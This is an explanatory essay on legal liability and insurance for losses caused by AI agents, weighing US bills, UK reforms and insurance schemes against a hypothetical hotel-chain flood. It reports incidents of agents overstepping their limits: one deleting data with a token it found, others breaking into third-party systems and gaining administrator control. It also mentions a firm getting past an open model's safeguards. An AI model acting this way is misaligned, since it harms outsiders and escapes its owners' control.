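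Cyber insurance covers costs such as investigating an intrusion and restoring systems, and lost business is commonly the largest part of a claim, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Most of these policies are written for security events, such as unauthorised access by a thief, but an agent can cause a loss using access its owner deliberately gave it. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurance firm Armilla AI, told Reuters that the hard cases are those with "no conventional attacker and potentially no unauthorized credential use."

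*When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) opens with the PocketOS deletion, a borderline case. Nobody attacked the company, but its agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS could therefore call the access unauthorised, while an insurer could answer that the company's own tool had used the company's own token.

The hotel chain's own cyber insurer might be the quickest to pay, if the policy covers the flood. The insurer would then take over the chain's claim against the operator and the others, but it would face the same gaps in the evidence and the same financial-loss rule, so it might bear the loss itself.

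### Are insurers leaving or adapting?

Reports conflict on how far insurers are withdrawing cover for AI. In August, Claims Journal found that most cyber insurers were clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions. QBE said that ordinary cyber losses remain covered when AI contributes to them. In November, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reported Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it, and that many companies have lost cover without knowing it.

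Both accounts may be right, because the first concerns cyber policies while Kenneally means business insurance more widely. Kenneally's company, DLTASKOP, sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risks, so it benefits from alarm about them. The same caution applies to the figure Hinton reports, that standard cyber controls did not help in 92 percent of AI incidents. If it is even roughly right, insurers can't price the risk from agents by asking about the usual precautions, such as multi-factor authentication.

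Claims Journal describes two further exclusions under discussion that would directly affect agents. One would exclude losses that a single model or platform causes at many organisations at once. The other would exclude losses from an agent that works as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers may not regard as a cyber event. The travel agency's script arguably fits the second, since nobody hacked it and it collected the prices.

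Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL insure against particular AI risks, including models that perform worse than promised, false outputs and intellectual-property claims. An operator would need to check that such a policy also covers harm to strangers, because cover for poor performance pays the operator or its customer. Insurers also have few past claims to base prices on.

Losses that happen together are harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 operators, each with a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 loss in a year. The expected total is $10 million a year. If the accidents are independent, the total will rarely exceed $13 million, and the insurer can set premiums to match. If instead the only risk is a faulty update to a model that all the operators use, which would make every agent fail, the expected total is still $10 million. But on average the insurer would have no claims in 99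 years out of 100 and $1 billion in claims in the other, which few insurers could survive.

This fear already limits how much cover the largest vendors can buy. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. One of its sources put the figure much lower, and all of them agreed that it fell far short of the claims the company might face. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle lawsuits. The next month it reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. A large vendor can still pay a hotel chain $200,000 from its own funds, but a small operator without cover can't.

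### Anthropic's warning to investors

An early version of Anthropic's prospectus warned prospective shareholders of claims from customers and users over rogue agents under an uncertain legal framework, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). Anthropic's standard terms make customers answer for claims connected with their use, but the company is unsure whether its contracts will protect it, as Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* notes.

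*Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the public filing of 26 October lists product liability, negligence, consumer protection and failure to warn among the possible claims, and treats whether AI is a product or a service as an open question. The filing also describes cybersecurity tests with an outside partner in which an error left the test environment connected to the internet and four models reached real computer systems. One used a stored password to take administrator control of a third party's system and viewed a person's personal data. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected. If that third party sued, the court would have to divide the fault between Anthropic and the partner, and would first need records showing who had set up the connection.

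Companies write such warnings broadly because investors can sue over risks they leave out. Anthropic's warnings take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. They are therefore poor evidence of how likely any one claim is, but better evidence of foresight. An outsider suing Anthropic for negligence could quote its warning that AI systems may "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and Anthropic would have to argue that foreseeing such harm in general is different from foreseeing the particular accident.

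## Which liability rules have been proposed, and where would each place the loss?

Most current proposals would make the model vendor or the operator pay, and almost none mention the sandbox host. Several would give the hotel chain nothing, because they compensate only certain people or punish only hacking. Congress has passed none of the American bills, and any still unpassed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

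### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and precautions. The loss should therefore fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, because that party will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Steven Shavell extended the argument with models of accidents that several parties could each make less likely.

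Suppose a flood like the one in the hotel example has a 2 percent chance of happening in a year and would cost $500,000, so the expected loss is $10,000. The operator can limit its agent's network use for $2,000, which cuts the chance to 0.4 percent and the expected loss by $8,000. The host can then make its default settings safer for $300, which cuts the chance to 0.2 percent and the expected loss by another $1,000.

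| Precautions | Cost | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Operator's limit | $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Operator's limit and host's default | $2,300 | $1,000 | $3,300 |

Both precautions are worth taking. If only the operator is liable, the host has no reason to spend $300 on its precaution, and a rule that makes only the host liable removes the operator's reason to set its limit, which is the more effective of the two. A contract could in theory solve this, because an operator that bore the whole loss would pay the host $300 for a setting worth $1,000 to it. In practice, operators accept standard terms in minutes, and few could estimate the risk.

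An operator with little money has a further reason not to act. An operator with $50,000 can lose no more than that, so the network limit is worth only $800 to it, or 1.6 percent of $50,000. It would need at least $125,000 in assets for spending $2,000 on the limit to make sense.

A gatekeeper is someone who can prevent a wrong by refusing to cooperate, as an accountant can by refusing to approve false accounts. Reinier Kraakman's 1986 article on gatekeepers would make them liable only if the law cannot reach or deter the wrongdoer, the gatekeeper lacks its own reasons to intervene, and it can detect the wrong reliably at a reasonable cost. The first condition holds when a sandbox host's customer is anonymous or nearly bankrupt. The host can meet the third for a flood of requests, which it can count, but would struggle to meet it for a stealthy break-in.

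Making both companies liable doesn't always lead both to take precautions. If the host always had to pay 20 percent of the loss, its share would be $100,000. The safer default would save it only 0.2 percent of that, or $200, so it would not spend $300 to adopt it. A negligence rule avoids this problem. A host that had adopted the default would owe nothing, while one that had not, and whose customer had been careful, would face a 0.4 percent chance of paying the full $500,000. Its expected cost would be $2,000, well above the $300 cost of the default. But the rule works only if the host owes outsiders a duty of care, and at present it usually doesn't.

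*Acting with AI* reaches a similar conclusion from legal doctrine. It criticises the habit of blaming only the user or only the company that built the system, since tort law has long had ways to divide a loss among several parties.

### Federal bills from before the July attack

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court when those systems cause harm. Hawley compares a harmful AI system to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can then sue the maker (Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

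The bill would allow claims against developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A claimant could show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a court could also infer a defect without proof of a specific one, if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and was not caused solely by something else. A two-day flood of requests from a price-collecting script could well meet that test.

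The bill's definition of a deployer, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, covers anyone who uses or operates an AI system for themselves or for a third party, so the travel agency and the operator would both be deployers. But a deployer would be liable only if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system, according to the committee's summary, and it could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. The travel agency would therefore owe nothing. The operator would find it harder to avoid liability, because it designed the agent and would probably count as a developer too.

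The bill counts financial injury as harm, so it could let the hotel chain avoid the rule that defeats its negligence claim in most states. It is less clear that a company could sue under the bill. The committee's summary of who could sue lists the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, but not companies. However, the bill's text defines a claimant as "any person", which in federal statutes normally includes companies, and the section headings in congress.wiki's *S. 2937* (2025) refer to harm to a "business or consumer". The chain has the stronger argument, though a court might have to decide.

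The AI LEAD Act would also restrict contract terms that unfairly limit liability, and it would override state law only where they conflict. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee. Durbin did not run for re-election in 2026, so the bill would need a new lead sponsor if it were reintroduced in 2027.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers instead. It covers AI that licensed professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use in their work. According to PYMNTS, a developer would get immunity only if it published its main design specifications and a model card, which describes the model's abilities and limits. The bill would not affect the hotel chain, because a travel agency is not a licensed profession. But if an engineer relied on an agent's faulty calculation, the loss would probably stay with the engineer or the engineer's insurer. By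 Calabresi's test, that makes sense where the professional can easily check the output, but not where the error is deep in code that the professional has no time to read.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, is much harder on developers. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), it would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, make developers strictly liable in some cases, and make waivers unenforceable. It would also allow joint and several liability, which would help the hotel chain if the operator were bankrupt. The draft would override some state AI laws but allow stronger state protections and leave general consumer law largely in place.

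### Bills drafted since the attack

On 1 October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as already introduced, while *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) refers to plans to introduce it.

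The Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026) describes the proposed tests more fully in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. A developer would face the same liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to provide reasonable safeguards. The standard contracts put most of the risk on the operator, but this bill would hold the developer to the stricter standard.

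The bill would matter much more in a case like the July attack on Hugging Face than in the hotel example. OpenAI knew that its agents could hack, because it was testing how well they did so, and it had removed safeguards. The bill would not require proof that OpenAI's staff knew of the break-in. For agents, it would in effect reverse the 2001 amendment that barred CFAA claims over negligently designed software. It would come too late for Hugging Face, since the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal penalties and courts rarely apply new civil liabilities to past events.

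The hotel chain would probably still lose. The travel agency's script did not break into anything, and safeguards against hacking would not have stopped an ordinary loop that requested public pages too quickly. The chain's best argument would be that the CFAA's definition of damage includes impaired availability, but it would have to persuade a court that the vendor should have had safeguards against that kind of damage too.

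Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would reach such accidents more directly. She released it on 7 October 2026 (Trahan release, Targeted News Service). According to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026), it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

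The hotel chain is such a third party. Its chance of recovering the $500,000 would depend on whether the final text covered lost profits and whether "developer" meant the company that built the agent, the company that built the model, or both. If "developer" meant only the model vendor, the operator would no longer have a legal reason to spend $2,000 on a network limit. The vendor could make the limit a condition of using its model, but it would have to check thousands of operators' settings.

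Other bills focus on prevention. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, and would require those companies to report incidents (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). Neither measure would compensate an outsider, though an incident report might help one identify whom to sue. A draft that senators were negotiating in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). California's ban on blaming the AI could be among them, depending on the final wording.

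### Lawsuits instead of new rules

In the autumn of 2026 the White House argued that existing liability law was a better safeguard than new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". At the White House on 29 September, AI executives signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm.

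Relying on lawsuits would leave some victims without a claim. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, said an agent might act in a way that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Negligence law fills part of that gap because it doesn't require intent, but it doesn't help the hotel chain, whose loss is purely financial. Bessent's word "creators" suggests that the model vendor should pay, whereas under the standard contracts the operator ends up paying if it can.

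Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the common law is flexible enough for new technology, but he also asked for legislation. According to LaCasse, he suggested letting victims sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent carries out a cyberattack, and imposing strict liability for serious injuries or deaths linked to such attacks. Strict liability would cover a patient seriously hurt when an agent disabled a hospital's systems, but not lost bookings.

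FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who refuses to treat agents as independent actors, wants to use the powers his agency already has. He said in September that when companies had blamed a runaway system, audit trails later showed that the system had done what it was told. Brinsa points out that the PocketOS agent is an exception because it broke its written rules. Ferguson also suggested that the FTC's authority over companies that hide data breaches could extend to AI developers.

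In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews. He argued that a company selling a tool with lawful uses is responsible only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will break the law with it. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. By the same reasoning, a sandbox host would not be liable until it had a specific warning about a customer. The hotel chain could not bring such a case itself, because the Federal Trade Commission Act doesn't let private parties sue.

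### The UK Law Commission

The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, published the discussion paper *AI and the Law* in July 2025. The paper described "liability gaps", in which an AI system causes harm but no person or company is legally responsible. It made no recommendations, but it raised the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, which would let a system owe money in its own right.

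Giving the agent legal personality would help the hotel chain only if the agent had assets or insurance. Otherwise it might make matters worse, because an operator could argue that the party at fault was an agent that could not pay. A company already gets much of this protection by putting a risky business into a subsidiary, but courts can at least examine what the subsidiary's directors knew and did.

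The Commission has also begun a review of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which contains the UK's strict liability rules for defective products. The Act applies to goods, and lawyers doubt that it covers software supplied online. Extending it to software would help a guest whose photographs an agent deleted, but the chain would still get nothing unless Parliament also changed the kinds of loss the Act covers.

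The Commission's earlier work on self-driving cars may be a better model. It led to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which each self-driving vehicle must have an authorised company that is responsible for how it drives. A similar rule for agents would give every outsider a named company to approach. The operator would be the natural choice, since it chooses the model, the sandbox and the limits.

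### Identity checks on cloud customers

Identity checks are the main proposal aimed directly at hosts. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the US Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. The department published a draft in January 2024 but had not finalized it when the Biden administration ended.

The draft covered services, including free trials, that let customers run software of their choice on rented processors, storage or networks, so it would include hosted sandboxes. A host would have to determine whether each customer was foreign and collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. The host could avoid some of these duties by running an approved programme to deter abuse.

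The rule would make the wrongdoer easier to find, which is the first thing a victim needs, but it would not make the host pay an outsider. A criminal could still use a stolen identity, and checking account holders would not reveal a stranger who had taken over an honest customer's sandbox, as OpenAI's agents did on Modal. Checks would also burden the students and small developers who now open accounts with an email address. Hosts could reduce that burden by checking only customers who want wide outbound access or large numbers of sandboxes.

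### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance addresses the problem of the operator with only $50,000. If the law required the operator to carry $500,000 of cover, an insurer would charge about $10,000 a year for the risk without a network limit and $2,000 with one, plus its costs and profit. The operator would save $8,000 in premiums by spending $2,000 on the limit, so it would have reason to add one even though it could not pay the claim itself. It would also save about $1,000 by choosing a host with safer defaults. The insurer would need a way to verify both precautions.

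The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) proposes strict liability for a subset of AI harms. It also proposes closer attention to agents and cyber risks, where it expects demand for insurance to grow. American law already combines liability and insurance for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each plant must carry the private insurance available, and after a large accident all plants contribute to a common fund. A similar fund could help if one faulty model made thousands of operators' agents fail at once, because a single insurer might not survive the loss.

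An insurance policy normally pays only what the operator legally owes, so the hotel chain would get nothing from the operator's insurer if the financial-loss rule defeated its claim. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a self-driving car's insurer pays the injured person first and then claims against whoever was responsible. If a similar rule applied to agents and covered lost profits, the chain could be paid before the operator, the vendor and the host had settled who was responsible.

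Weil has proposed letting courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, to address risks that are too large to insure. A company with $10 billion has no more to lose from a $100 billion disaster than from a $10 billion one, so ordinary damages don't give it enough reason to prevent the larger disaster. The July attack fits this proposal because the harm was limited but agents had administrator control of parts of another company's systems. The hotel flood doesn't fit, because even a bad outcome would cost about as much as an operator's insurance could cover.

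### Certified agents

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he cited the attack (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). He had published a draft three weeks earlier, and its original aim was to promote competition. The bill is meant to give customers a real choice of agents, so that a few large companies don't dominate the market (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act*, 2026). The FTC would keep a register of trusted agents.

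A registered agent would owe its user duties similar to a trustee's. The draft would bar the agent from acting against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations and from causing the user reasonably foreseeable harm, according to Senator Mark Warner's office. The agent would have to keep real-time records of its actions and get the user's specific consent before passing its authority to another agent.

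These duties protect the travel agency rather than the hotel chain. The records could help the chain prove its case, but the draft requires the agent to give them to the user, who can order their deletion. The consent rule would also discourage the undocumented handoffs between companies' agents that make fault hard to trace.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, use an economic model to examine who should decide whether a user's agent may operate inside an online account. If the platform decides, it can shut out useful agents after others have invested in them. If the user decides, the agent's supplier has too little reason to invest in safety, because some of the harm falls on others. Zhang and Xu favour a more ambitious form of certification, under which the platform can't exclude a certified agent merely for being automated but can refuse any other agent.

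Certification in this scheme would require an agent to respect rate limits, keep an audit trail and let the user withdraw permission. A rate limit would have prevented the hotel flood, but the scheme covers only agents that use an existing account, not scripts that read public pages. Zhang and Xu's simulations show how such a rule could work, but because they rest on assumed numbers, they don't establish how much harm it would prevent.

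Some proposals would go further and protect certified developers from lawsuits. A California bill of 2025, SB 813, originally offered developers a defence to some injury claims if an approved private body had certified their models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) calls this approach the carrot, because companies get immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. The group warns that the safe harbours lawmakers have proposed might bring little useful oversight. Certification also takes place before an operator makes choices about speed, access and supervision, and an immune vendor would have less reason to correct a fault that the auditors had missed.

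### Where the hotel chain's loss would fall

The table assumes that each proposal became law in its current form before the flood.

| Proposal | Status | Who would bear the $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced September 2025 | The operator, and the vendor if its model was defective, provided companies can sue |
| RISE Act | Introduced June 2025 | The hotel chain, as now in most states |
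| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft, March 2026 | The operator or the vendor, if the claim covers lost profits |
| AI AGENT Act | Introduced July 2026 | The hotel chain |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced October 2026 | Probably the hotel chain |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, October 2026 | The developer, if the claim covers lost profits |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Draft rule, January 2024 | The hotel chain |
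| Compulsory insurance | Proposed by academics and policy groups | The operator's insurer, but only if the operator is liable |

Of these, only the identity rule was written for companies that rent out computers. The published summaries of the liability bills refer to developers, deployers, operators and distributors. A host might become a deployer if a court decided that it "operates" an AI system for a third party, but a company that only runs a customer's script has a good argument that it does not. Under the bills, whether the host takes the $300 precaution would therefore depend on contracts, customer pressure and the uncertain duty of care under existing law.

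### The dispute over strict liability

Strict liability need not make companies spend more on safety than negligence does. Even a company that bore the entire loss would refuse a third precaution that cost $1,500 and saved $1,000. In the example, the $1,000 of expected loss that remains after both companies have taken reasonable care falls on outsiders under negligence and on the company under strict liability. Shavell pointed out that who bears this remaining loss also affects how much of an activity people undertake. If an agent's work was worth less than the $1,000 of harm it caused each year, only strict liability would give the operator a reason to stop.

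Supporters of strict liability also say that fault is hard to prove. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, argues that "victims can't prove what they can't see" when a few companies hold the evidence. Its model bill would impose strict liability on developers of the most powerful systems, but only for catastrophic harm. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), republished from The Conversation, argues more broadly that the companies seeking large revenues from AI, rather than society, should bear its risks.

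Lawmakers can make proof easier without abolishing fault, which weakens the argument that strict liability is needed because proof is difficult. The AI LEAD Act would let courts infer a defect from the kind of accident, and the EU's new product rules include presumptions and compulsory disclosure. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have done something similar for claims based on fault. Such rules would help the hotel chain get the operator's logs. They wouldn't help if the logs showed that the operator had been careful, and the question would then be whether it is fair for the chain to bear the loss.

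Opponents worry that liability would discourage innovation. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's bills, including the AI LEAD Act, would set back American AI and the economy. The best economic argument for this view is that inventors keep only a small part of the benefits they create, about 2 percent by the economist William Nordhaus's 2004 estimate. If they had to pay for all the harm their agents cause, they might withhold agents that do much more good than damage. But without liability, the hotel chain pays for that public benefit through its lost bookings. If agents deserve a subsidy, taxpayers could fund it more fairly than the people agents injure.

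Small companies could suffer more than large ones, since a vendor can absorb a $500,000 claim that would bankrupt a start-up. The AI policy writer Dean Ball objects that differing state rules would burden start-ups and open-source developers. His draft statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), would instead clarify the common law and pause new state rules for three years. The Future of Life Institute answers that small companies already carry the risk, because vendors use their contracts to pass it on. Its second model bill would void those contracts, treat the vendor as the manufacturer and divide the loss according to each company's contribution. For the operator in the hotel example, no longer having to indemnify its suppliers might matter more than losing the defence that it had taken care.

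Requesters have the strongest case for lighter treatment. Pearson (2026) proposes a "negligence shield" for end users, arguing that models are too complex and unpredictable for ordinary liability rules to work well. Calabresi's test supports Pearson here, because the travel agency asked for public prices and had no easy way to prevent the flood. The test wouldn't support protecting an agency that ignored a complaint, because that agency could easily have stopped the job.

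Open models, which anyone can download, are the hardest case for developer liability. Their makers can't watch how people use them, correct copies already in circulation or collect an indemnity from strangers. If the operator had run such a model, strict liability would make its maker pay for a flood that the operator could have prevented for $2,000. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would release the maker if someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably, but connecting an unaltered model to an ordinary agent is not a substantial or unforeseeable change. Faced with that liability, a maker that gives its model away might stop publishing it.

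More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open models, which they say strengthen defences and transparency, according to 葉. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that they do. The British security company Mindgard got past the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, and made it produce information about terrorism and biological weapons. If users can easily remove a model's safeguards, the last effective precaution may be to withhold the model, and only its maker can do that. This supports holding makers liable when a published model helps someone carry out an attack that its safeguards should have prevented. It does not support making them pay for damage from a price-collecting script with no pause in its loop, because the operator could have fixed the script.
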